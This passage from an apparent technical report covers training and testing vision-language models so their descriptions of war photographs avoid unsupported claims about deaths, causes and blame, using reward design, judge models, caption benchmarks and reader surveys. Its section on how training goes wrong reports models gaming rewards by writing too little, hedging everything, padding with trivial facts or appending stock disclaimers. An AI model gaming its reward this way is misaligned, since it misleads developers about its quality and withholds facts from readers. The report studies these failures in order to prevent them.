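Another kind of reward asks the model to state a confidence, *p*, with its answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both combine correctness with the Brier score, which measures how far the stated confidence was from the outcome:

$$R = c - (p - c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "missile strike" is right 55% of the time, a model that states 55% confidence scores 0.30 on average, and one that states 95% scores 0.14.

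But the reward also encourages guessing, because a model that is right with probability *q* and states that probability accurately earns *q*² on average, which is never below zero. The reward can therefore produce a well-calibrated "missile strike, 55% confident" where the description should mention only heavy damage. The developer still has to set a confidence threshold below which the model leaves the claim out. Training also needs photographs of damage whose cause investigators have established, and these are scarce. If they come mainly from cities under missile attack, the model can become well calibrated by learning how common missile strikes are in those cities rather than how to identify a strike from a photograph.

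### Training on the written specification

A developer can also turn a specification into training data. A judge model is given the image, two candidate descriptions, and a clause from the specification, such as the draft rule against stating an unsupported cause. It picks the description that follows the clause better and gives a reason. Its choices become preference pairs or rewards, so a few pages of text can produce far more labels than people could write.

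The weakness is that the judge has to interpret the text. If the judge also assumes a blanket-covered shape is a body, it will mark "body" as visible and reward the error the clause forbids. People should label the difficult cases and check whether the judge agrees. A judge from a different developer may help, but two models trained on similar captions can make the same assumption.

### A demonstration with descriptions of disabled people

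The closest test of these methods comes from research on disability. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) studied how descriptions change when a request mentions a disability that the picture doesn't show. They used 200 realistic synthetic images of people at work or in everyday activities. Fifteen models described each image once after a neutral request and nine more times after requests to consider that the person might have a particular kind of disability. Pairing each of those nine descriptions with the neutral one gave 1,800 pairs per model.

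The added words often changed a description completely. Grok 4 used 94 words to describe a picture of a woman reading in a library. After a mention of mental health disorders, it used 929 words for the same picture and linked her concentration to anxiety, depression, autism and compulsive behaviour.

A language model measured this "interpretation shift" by comparing the two descriptions, without access to the image, and marking whether the later one contained speculation about the person's abilities, inner state or limitations. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 90% of a sample of 120 responses.

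The researchers then added an instruction to be "factual and neutral, avoiding assumptions, stereotypes or character judgments". The share of pairs with an interpretation shift fell sharply:

| Model | Original request | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3% | 31.9% |
| Pixtral 12B | 76.3% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 30.8% | 4.8% |
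| InternVL3 2B | 25.3% | 1.9% |

The average for all fifteen models fell from about 44% to 6%. The published results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after the change are almost identical, which may be a copying error, but excluding both models barely affects the averages. Before the change, GPT-4o speculated in only 2.7% of pairs, partly because it wholly or partly declined to describe the person in 41.7%.

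Panda and colleagues also tried preference training on the two smallest models, Qwen2.5-VL 3B and InternVL3 2B, using 1,045 photographs of single people. When the judge flagged the description that followed a mention of disability, they used the neutral description as the preferred answer. They report that this worked better and more consistently than the instruction and removed stereotypes and pitying language entirely, but they give no figures. The instruction had already brought both models below 5%, so there was little speculation left to remove. A developer should therefore try a clear instruction first, then train the model to fix what remains.

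Some of this probably carries over to war photographs, because in both settings a few words suggest a familiar story and the model reinterprets ordinary details to fit it. A mention of anxiety leads the model to describe concentration as tension, and a mention of an air strike could lead it to describe kneeling as grief.

But the audit's judge used the neutral description as its only record of the facts, so it could not detect an error that also appeared in the description it was judging. For example, a model may write "body" when describing the courtyard photograph, even without any prompting. The preferred description in every training pair ignored the added context, which in a war may be true and important. A resident's account of yesterday's air strike belongs in the answer, attributed to the resident. The images were also calm and artificial, and the audit didn't measure whether cautious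 descriptions left out important facts.

### How training goes wrong

The easiest way for a model to avoid unsupported claims is to write very little. In the *ClaimDiff-RL* experiments, when the model was trained with a single overall score, the reward rose quickly, but the descriptions became much shorter and missed more facts. On a separate test of captions, the model's score for counting objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 when the judge had no reference description. If the reward rises while descriptions of war photographs get shorter, the developer should check whether they are leaving out rifles, wounds and tied hands. The researchers also gave a description only a neutral reward when the judge found no differences, so that an empty one couldn't earn full marks.

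A model can also avoid being marked wrong by hedging every clause. *ClaimDiff-RL* used a judge that counted a hedge as an error when the image supported a definite claim, and it also reduced the reward for descriptions with too many phrases such as "possibly" or "might be". Penalizing hedges by number would be risky for war photographs, because it could train the model to drop "possibly an unexploded mortar round" from a warning. The penalty should apply only to hedges on plainly visible facts.

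If every preferred answer about rubble ends with "The image does not show what caused the damage", the model may learn to end any description of rubble that way, whether or not the sentence is true. The fault is evident when the model writes that a missile destroyed the building and then adds the disclaimer. Varying the wording won't fix this on its own. The training set also needs pictures for which the disclaimer would be false, such as one of a missile going through a wall.

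A model may be careful only with pictures like those in its training set. After training on daylight photographs of ruined flats, it might describe the courtyard well but still write "three dead soldiers" about a thermal image from a drone, or "starving" about a child in a hospital bed. It might also describe a picture carefully when asked for a description but speculate when asked for a caption to post. Its caution can also vary with who is in the picture. In the disability audit, models speculated most about white men and least about black women. A training set for war photographs should therefore include fighters and civilians from both sides, images from several kinds of camera, and many kinds of request. The developer should also leave whole categories out of training and test whether the model is careful with those too.

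## Testing whether descriptions mislead

After training, a developer still has to test whether the model's descriptions give readers false beliefs. The usual caption metrics don't measure this. Most compare a description with human-written captions or check whether the objects it mentions are in the picture. A description can score well on both and still convince readers of an air strike that never happened.

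### Why common caption scores miss the problem

The metrics BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr count the words and short phrases that a description shares with human captions. SPICE, as Wang and colleagues explain, turns each text into a set of objects, attributes and relationships and compares the sets. If the people who wrote the captions speculated, a model scores higher on all five metrics by speculating in the same way.

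Suppose a worker captioned the courtyard photograph "A man mourns over a body after an air strike." The description "A man mourns over a body" shares all six of its words with that caption, while "A man kneels beside a shape" shares only three. Real scoring methods are more complex and usually use several human captions, but a description that repeats a guess still scores higher if most of the workers made the same guess.

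*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* introduced a score called CHAIR to catch captions that mention things missing from the picture. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) defines its main version as:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

According to *THRONE* (2024), CHAIR recognises only the 80 object classes in COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. The classes include frisbees and toasters but no rifles, missiles or blankets. "A father mourns his son after an air strike" would pass for any picture containing people, because people are the only objects in the sentence that CHAIR could recognise. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) notes that short answers also tend to score better because they contain fewer chances for error.

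*Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes another test, POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions about objects. A model can answer these correctly and still write that a missile hit the flats.

### What the newer benchmarks measure

Current models write whole paragraphs, so recent benchmarks check many facts in each description. *CaptionQA* (2025) uses questions about the picture to score how well a caption supports later tasks. *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses an average of 74 questions about each of 346 images. A language model answers them from the caption alone and can choose "not mentioned". Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and accuracy is the share of those answers that are right.

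| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 36.4% | 173 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.9% | 50.5% | 222 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.4% | 58.3% | 349 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 73.7% | 561 |

All thirteen models scored between 92.7% and 94.5% on accuracy, so they differed mainly in how much they described. Gemini's lead may be partly due to how the test was built, since Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the image regions and helped write the questions.

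War is one of the benchmark's 37 subject areas, but an average of about nine images per area is too few for a reliable score. The images also come from public collections that models may have seen in training. More importantly, the right answer to every question is one of four statements about something visible, never "the image does not show this", so a caption's score does not fall if it adds an air strike that isn't in the image.

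Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, use checklists drawn from long human captions, whose writers had instructions not to speculate. A language model marks each item as correct, wrong or not mentioned in the caption under test:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{correct} + \text{wrong}}{\text{all items}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{wrong}}$$

Some models described more than others but did so less accurately. The precision score ignores anything that isn't on the checklist, so a description of the courtyard could get every item right, add an unsupported claim of an air strike and still score 100%.

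In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people check every word of captions by Gemini 3 Pro that averaged over 200 words. They found errors in 26% of the captions for nature photographs and 88% of those for film stills, which are probably more like war photographs because they often show people interacting. The researchers had asked Gemini to give verifiable facts and not to interpret mood or what would happen next, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model guesses at grief or motive.

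### Choosing the photographs

A developer can use these benchmarks to check visible details, but needs a separate test for unwarranted inferences. That test should start with photographs with documented histories, including where and when they were taken and what caused any damage. Agencies, photographers and human rights investigators hold such records.

The test should use photographs that were not in the model's training data. A famous photograph may have appeared there with its original caption, so the model could write "air strike" from memory, and its description would not show how it handles an unfamiliar picture. The best candidates are unpublished photographs and pictures newer than the training data. With search switched off, the developer can ask the model who took each picture and when, and drop any that it identifies, though a wrong answer doesn't prove that the picture is unfamiliar.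 The developer should also keep the collection private, because later models may train on anything it publishes.

The test collection should include photographs for which the obvious guess is wrong. If missiles caused all the damage in the collection, the description "missile strike" would never mislead readers, and the test would not catch a system that names causes the photographs don't show. Some photographs should therefore show flats ruined by gas explosions or earthquakes, and some should show blankets covering belongings rather than bodies.

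A correct guess still counts as an unsupported claim. The developer needs the records to find out which of the readers' beliefs are false and to test whether the model uses a reliable finding when given one.

### Scoring the claims

Before reading any description, at least two people should look at the image and list the visible facts that could change what a reader thinks happened. They then split the description into claims and mark whether the evidence the model received supports each one, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled. Only supported claims count in the description's favour.

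Software can make the first attempt at splitting a description into claims. In *OmniHallu* (2026), automatic splitting of text about images scored 0.96 for coverage and 0.92 for agreement when compared with splitting done by people. The image captions averaged only about four claims, so people should check the software's splitting of longer texts.

Here are invented results for two descriptions of the same photograph:

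| | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 12 | 5 |
| Claims supported | 9 (75%) | 5 (100%) |
| Important visible facts covered | 8 of 10 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

B scores higher on support but leaves out seven important facts, possibly including the rifle. A scores higher on coverage but makes three unsupported claims. The harmonic mean, a common way to average two such scores, is 0.77 for A and 0.46 for B, but it doesn't reflect how serious the unsupported claims are. A would get the same 0.77 whether those claims were about the blanket's fabric, the building's age and the time of day, or about an air strike, a dead child and a grieving father.

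A model can also raise its support score by padding. If A added eight trivial true claims, such as the colour of the ground, support would rise from 75% to 85%, but all its errors would remain. A developer should therefore also report the number of serious unsupported claims per hundred descriptions and which kinds of important facts are missing.

A description can get full marks for support and coverage and still mislead through the order of its sentences. Reviewers can only guess what readers will conclude from it, so finding out requires testing it with readers.

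### Measuring what readers infer

Advertising regulators have faced the same problem. *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation* (Andrews and Maronick, 1995) describes a case about Lean Cuisine frozen meals, which Stouffer advertised as always containing less than one gram of sodium. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked people open questions about what the advertisements meant, between 43% and 60% answered that the meals were low in sodium, while only 5% to 14% said something like "lower". The FTC ruled that Stouffer had misrepresented the meals as low in sodium.

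The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, which is also a sensible standard for a description. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025) reports that American courts have accepted similar surveys as evidence of how consumers interpreted allegedly misleading advertisements.

A developer can adapt the method as follows:

1. Randomly give each reader either the model's description or a control text, which is a careful human description of the same photograph at about the same length.
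2. Ask an open question, such as "What do you think happened here?" Closed questions can suggest answers, so they should come later.
3. Ask whether certain propositions are true, in random order, with "don't know" as an option. Include unsupported propositions ("An air strike damaged the building") and visible facts ("One man had a rifle").
4. Include a plausible proposition that neither text suggests, such as "This happened in winter", to find out how many people agree with almost anything.
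5. Compare the two groups, counting "don't know" answers in the totals.

Suppose 70 of 100 people who read the model's description believe that an air strike damaged the building, compared with 45 of 100 who read the control text. The difference is 25 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for it is:

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = 0.25 \pm 0.13$$

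*p* is the share of each group that holds the belief, and *n* is the group's size. The interval runs from about 12 to 38 points. This is good evidence that the description made the belief more common, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With 400 people in each group and the same shares, the interval would run from about 18 to 32 points.

Nearly half of the control group believed an air strike had damaged the building after reading a careful description, perhaps because they expect air strikes in a war. The developer could add "The image does not show what damaged the building" to that description and see whether fewer people believe this.

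Such statements need testing too. In an FTC study of food advertisements, the wording of one disclosure confused many respondents. Beliefs about what the advertisements left out were also hard to measure, because in some groups only a third to a half of consumers would choose an answer about nutrients the advertisement hadn't mentioned. For an unsupported claim about a photograph, "don't know" is often the best answer, so the developer should recruit enough people to allow for those responses.

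A developer should test many descriptions, because one can't show how a model usually describes photographs. But if the developer tests five propositions for each of 40 descriptions, about five of the 200 comparisons will seem to show a misleading description by chance alone. The developer should therefore choose the most important propositions in advance and combine results across photographs.

The test readers should resemble the people who will use the product. Stouffer objected that the FTC had surveyed only women aged 25 to 54, though the judge saw no evidence that this changed the result. Sighted volunteers are a poor substitute for blind readers, who may have years of experience with faulty descriptions. Diamond and colleagues recommend that a survey report explain how the researchers chose the sample, how many people responded and whether they paid attention.

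Results may change when readers can also see the picture, because they might notice a rifle that the description left out or take the ruins as confirmation of an air strike. The developer should therefore repeat the test with the image beside both texts. Suppose 68 of 100 readers of the model's description now believe there was an air strike, compared with 60 of 100 readers of the control text. The description's measured effect has shrunk to eight points, but most readers still hold an unsupported belief, and the picture may be the main reason. Better wording can't always prevent this. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, found some news previews in which rewriting the headline did not remove a misleading impression because it came from the image.

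### Tests that change one detail

Some faults appear only when a developer compares descriptions. A model might write "soldier" when a man with a rifle wears one side's flag and "militant" when he wears the other's. In a paired test, the developer changes only one detail. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) uses this design to test how models understand language, keeping a question such as "Have you done your homework?" fixed and changing only the situation in which someone asks it.

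For war photographs, a developer could change:

- the apparent side, by editing the flag on a sleeve;
- the nationality, by changing the country in the caption;
- the accompanying text, by supplying a post that blames the army, a post that blames the rebels, or no post.

The description should mention the new flag and attribute each post to its author, but its verbs, its account of the damage and whether it mentions the rifle should not change. The developer also has to run each unchanged input several times, because a model may answer the same request in different words.

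Suppose a developer edits the flag in 200 photographs, making 200 pairs that differ only in which side's flag appears. The model writes "militant" only for the first side in 30 pairs and only for the second side in 10. In the other 160, it uses the word for both sides or neither. If the flag had no effect, the 40 unequal pairs should divide roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about once in 450 tests.

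Counting words by category can reveal differences nobody thought to look for. Van Miltenburg (2020), in *How do image description systems describe people?*, built a grammar that sorted the nouns and adjectives in descriptions by nine older systems. The systems mentioned hair colour only for women and ethnicity only for Asian people. A similar grammar for war photographs could group words for fighters, victims and violent acts. People would still have to check the matches, because van Miltenburg's grammar wrongly treated "big" in "a big crowd" as a description of someone's build.

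To find the source of a difference, Wang and colleagues compare what a system's image-recognition stage detects with what its caption mentions. A developer can ask a current model separately whether anyone in the picture has a rifle. If the model answers correctly but omits the rifle from its descriptions of only one side, the fault probably lies in how it selects details.

### Whether a model can do the judging

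Reader surveys are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model as the judge. The judge has to notice implicatures, which are things a description suggests without stating. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on 271 examples, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Source of the implicature | People | A leading model |
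|---|---|---|
| Implied causes in news articles | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Two-line conversations from earlier test sets | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4) |
| Real telephone conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The news result is encouraging, since a description is more like a news report than a telephone call, but it is based on only 31 examples. The models may also have relied on what they already expected. For sentences with "some", two of them correctly answered "not all" every time, even when the researchers had removed the sentences. Similarly, a judge might report that a description suggests an air strike because the judge associates ruins with air strikes. The developer can check for this by asking the same question without the description. If the answer stays the same, it is weak evidence about the wording.

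Models were even worse at recognising when a speaker suggested something and later withdrew it. In the telephone conversations, the best model recognised both the suggestion and its withdrawal in 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people. A model used as a judge may therefore be wrong about whether "The image does not show what caused the collapse" corrects readers' assumptions.

Models can also read too much into a sentence. In one of Arai and Ren's examples, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, while a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." On 400 difficult examples, the models scored 45% to 67% and people averaged 88%. Arai and Ren selected these examples partly because people and models had disagreed on them, so the gap is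 probably smaller for ordinary sentences. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), models' agreement with the most common human reading ranged from 33% for GPT-3.5 to 87% for GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues tested whether models could recognise news previews that were true but misleading because of what they left out. The largest model they tested, Qwen3-VL-235B, caught 76% of the misleading previews and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. The 8B version caught 42%. After being trained to explain what was missing, it caught 88% but wrongly flagged 16% of the fair previews. The test included only previews on which two other models had agreed, so it left out the cases most likely to divide human readers.

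A developer should test a judge on mistakes that models have actually made. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66 out of 1 at locating errors that the researchers had planted in captions, but only 0.12 at locating real ones.

The judge's questions can follow the format in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), where the answer options are an implied meaning, a literal one and two unrelated ones, in random order. For the description "A man kneels beside a body after the strike," the implied option would be that the strike killed the person. The developer can then compare the judge's choices with readers' choices.

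Simple agreement can make a judge look better than it is. The linguists who checked Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' examples agreed on 85% of their first batch, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.34:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which was about 77% because the linguists found most of the examples plausible. If 97% of the claims in a set of descriptions are supported, a judge that approves every claim agrees with people 97% of the time and catches no errors. A developer should therefore report the share of serious errors the judge catches.

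These results all concern text or ordinary pictures, and newer models may do better. They support using a model to flag suspicious descriptions for people to check, but give little reason to let it decide alone whether a description misleads.

### Who should judge when a war divides opinion

The reader survey measures what actual readers conclude, so participants don't need to be neutral. It should include supporters of each side and people with no connection to the war, with blind readers in every group. The developer should publish each group's results separately. If 20% of one side's supporters and 60% of the other's conclude that the army was responsible, the 40% average hides the difference between them.

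The judges who decide whether an image supports a claim need to be fair, because their decisions determine what counts as an error. If a developer chose the judges by itself, it might favour people who share its staff's assumptions about the war. An independent body, such as a university with no stake in the conflict, could recruit equal numbers from each side and some people from neither. The judges should not know which model wrote a description. The body should publish how it chose them but withhold their names, because taking part could put them in danger.

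Paired tests can also expose biased judges. If a judge accepts "soldier" for a man pictured with one flag but rejects it for the same man pictured with the other flag, loyalty may be influencing the decision.

Partisan judges might try to block facts they dislike, so the organisers should apply the same limit on objections as when sorting claims. The judges also shouldn't vote on whether to accept an investigation's finding about who was responsible, because that depends on the investigation's evidence, which most of them won't have examined.

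### A proposed release checklist

These pass marks are this report's own proposal, and no study has shown that they are right. They apply to a model that will describe war photographs for the public.

| Test | Proposed pass mark |
|---|---|
| Serious unsupported claims about death, cause, blame, identity or legal status | None in descriptions of 300 unfamiliar photographs |
| All claims | At least 95% supported |
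| Important visible facts | At least 80% covered in full descriptions, including at least 95% of visible weapons, wounds and restraints |
| Reader inferences | For each unsupported proposition chosen in advance, the top of the 95% interval is less than 10 points above the control text |
| Paired tests | The 95% interval for the difference between sides stays within 3 points for status words, mentions of weapons and blame |
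| Established findings | The model states and attributes at least 95% of the reliable findings it receives |
| Refusals | No more than 1% of requests for a description |
| Model judge | Catches at least 90% of the serious errors that people found in real descriptions; otherwise, people check every test description |

If the model makes no serious errors in 300 photographs, its true error rate for similar pictures is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 10,000 errors in a million descriptions. The reader test needs about 400 people in each group to give a confidence interval of about seven percentage points either side of the measured difference.

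A model should have to pass every row, since good coverage doesn't make up for inventing a killing. The developer should test the finished product with the image sizes, instructions and search tools that users will have. This would also avoid the kind of dispute that followed Full Fact's trial. The developer should repeat the tests with new photographs whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

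If a model's only failure is making unsupported claims about what caused damage, the developer could still use it to suggest search tags in a closed archive, but not to write alt text for a news site.
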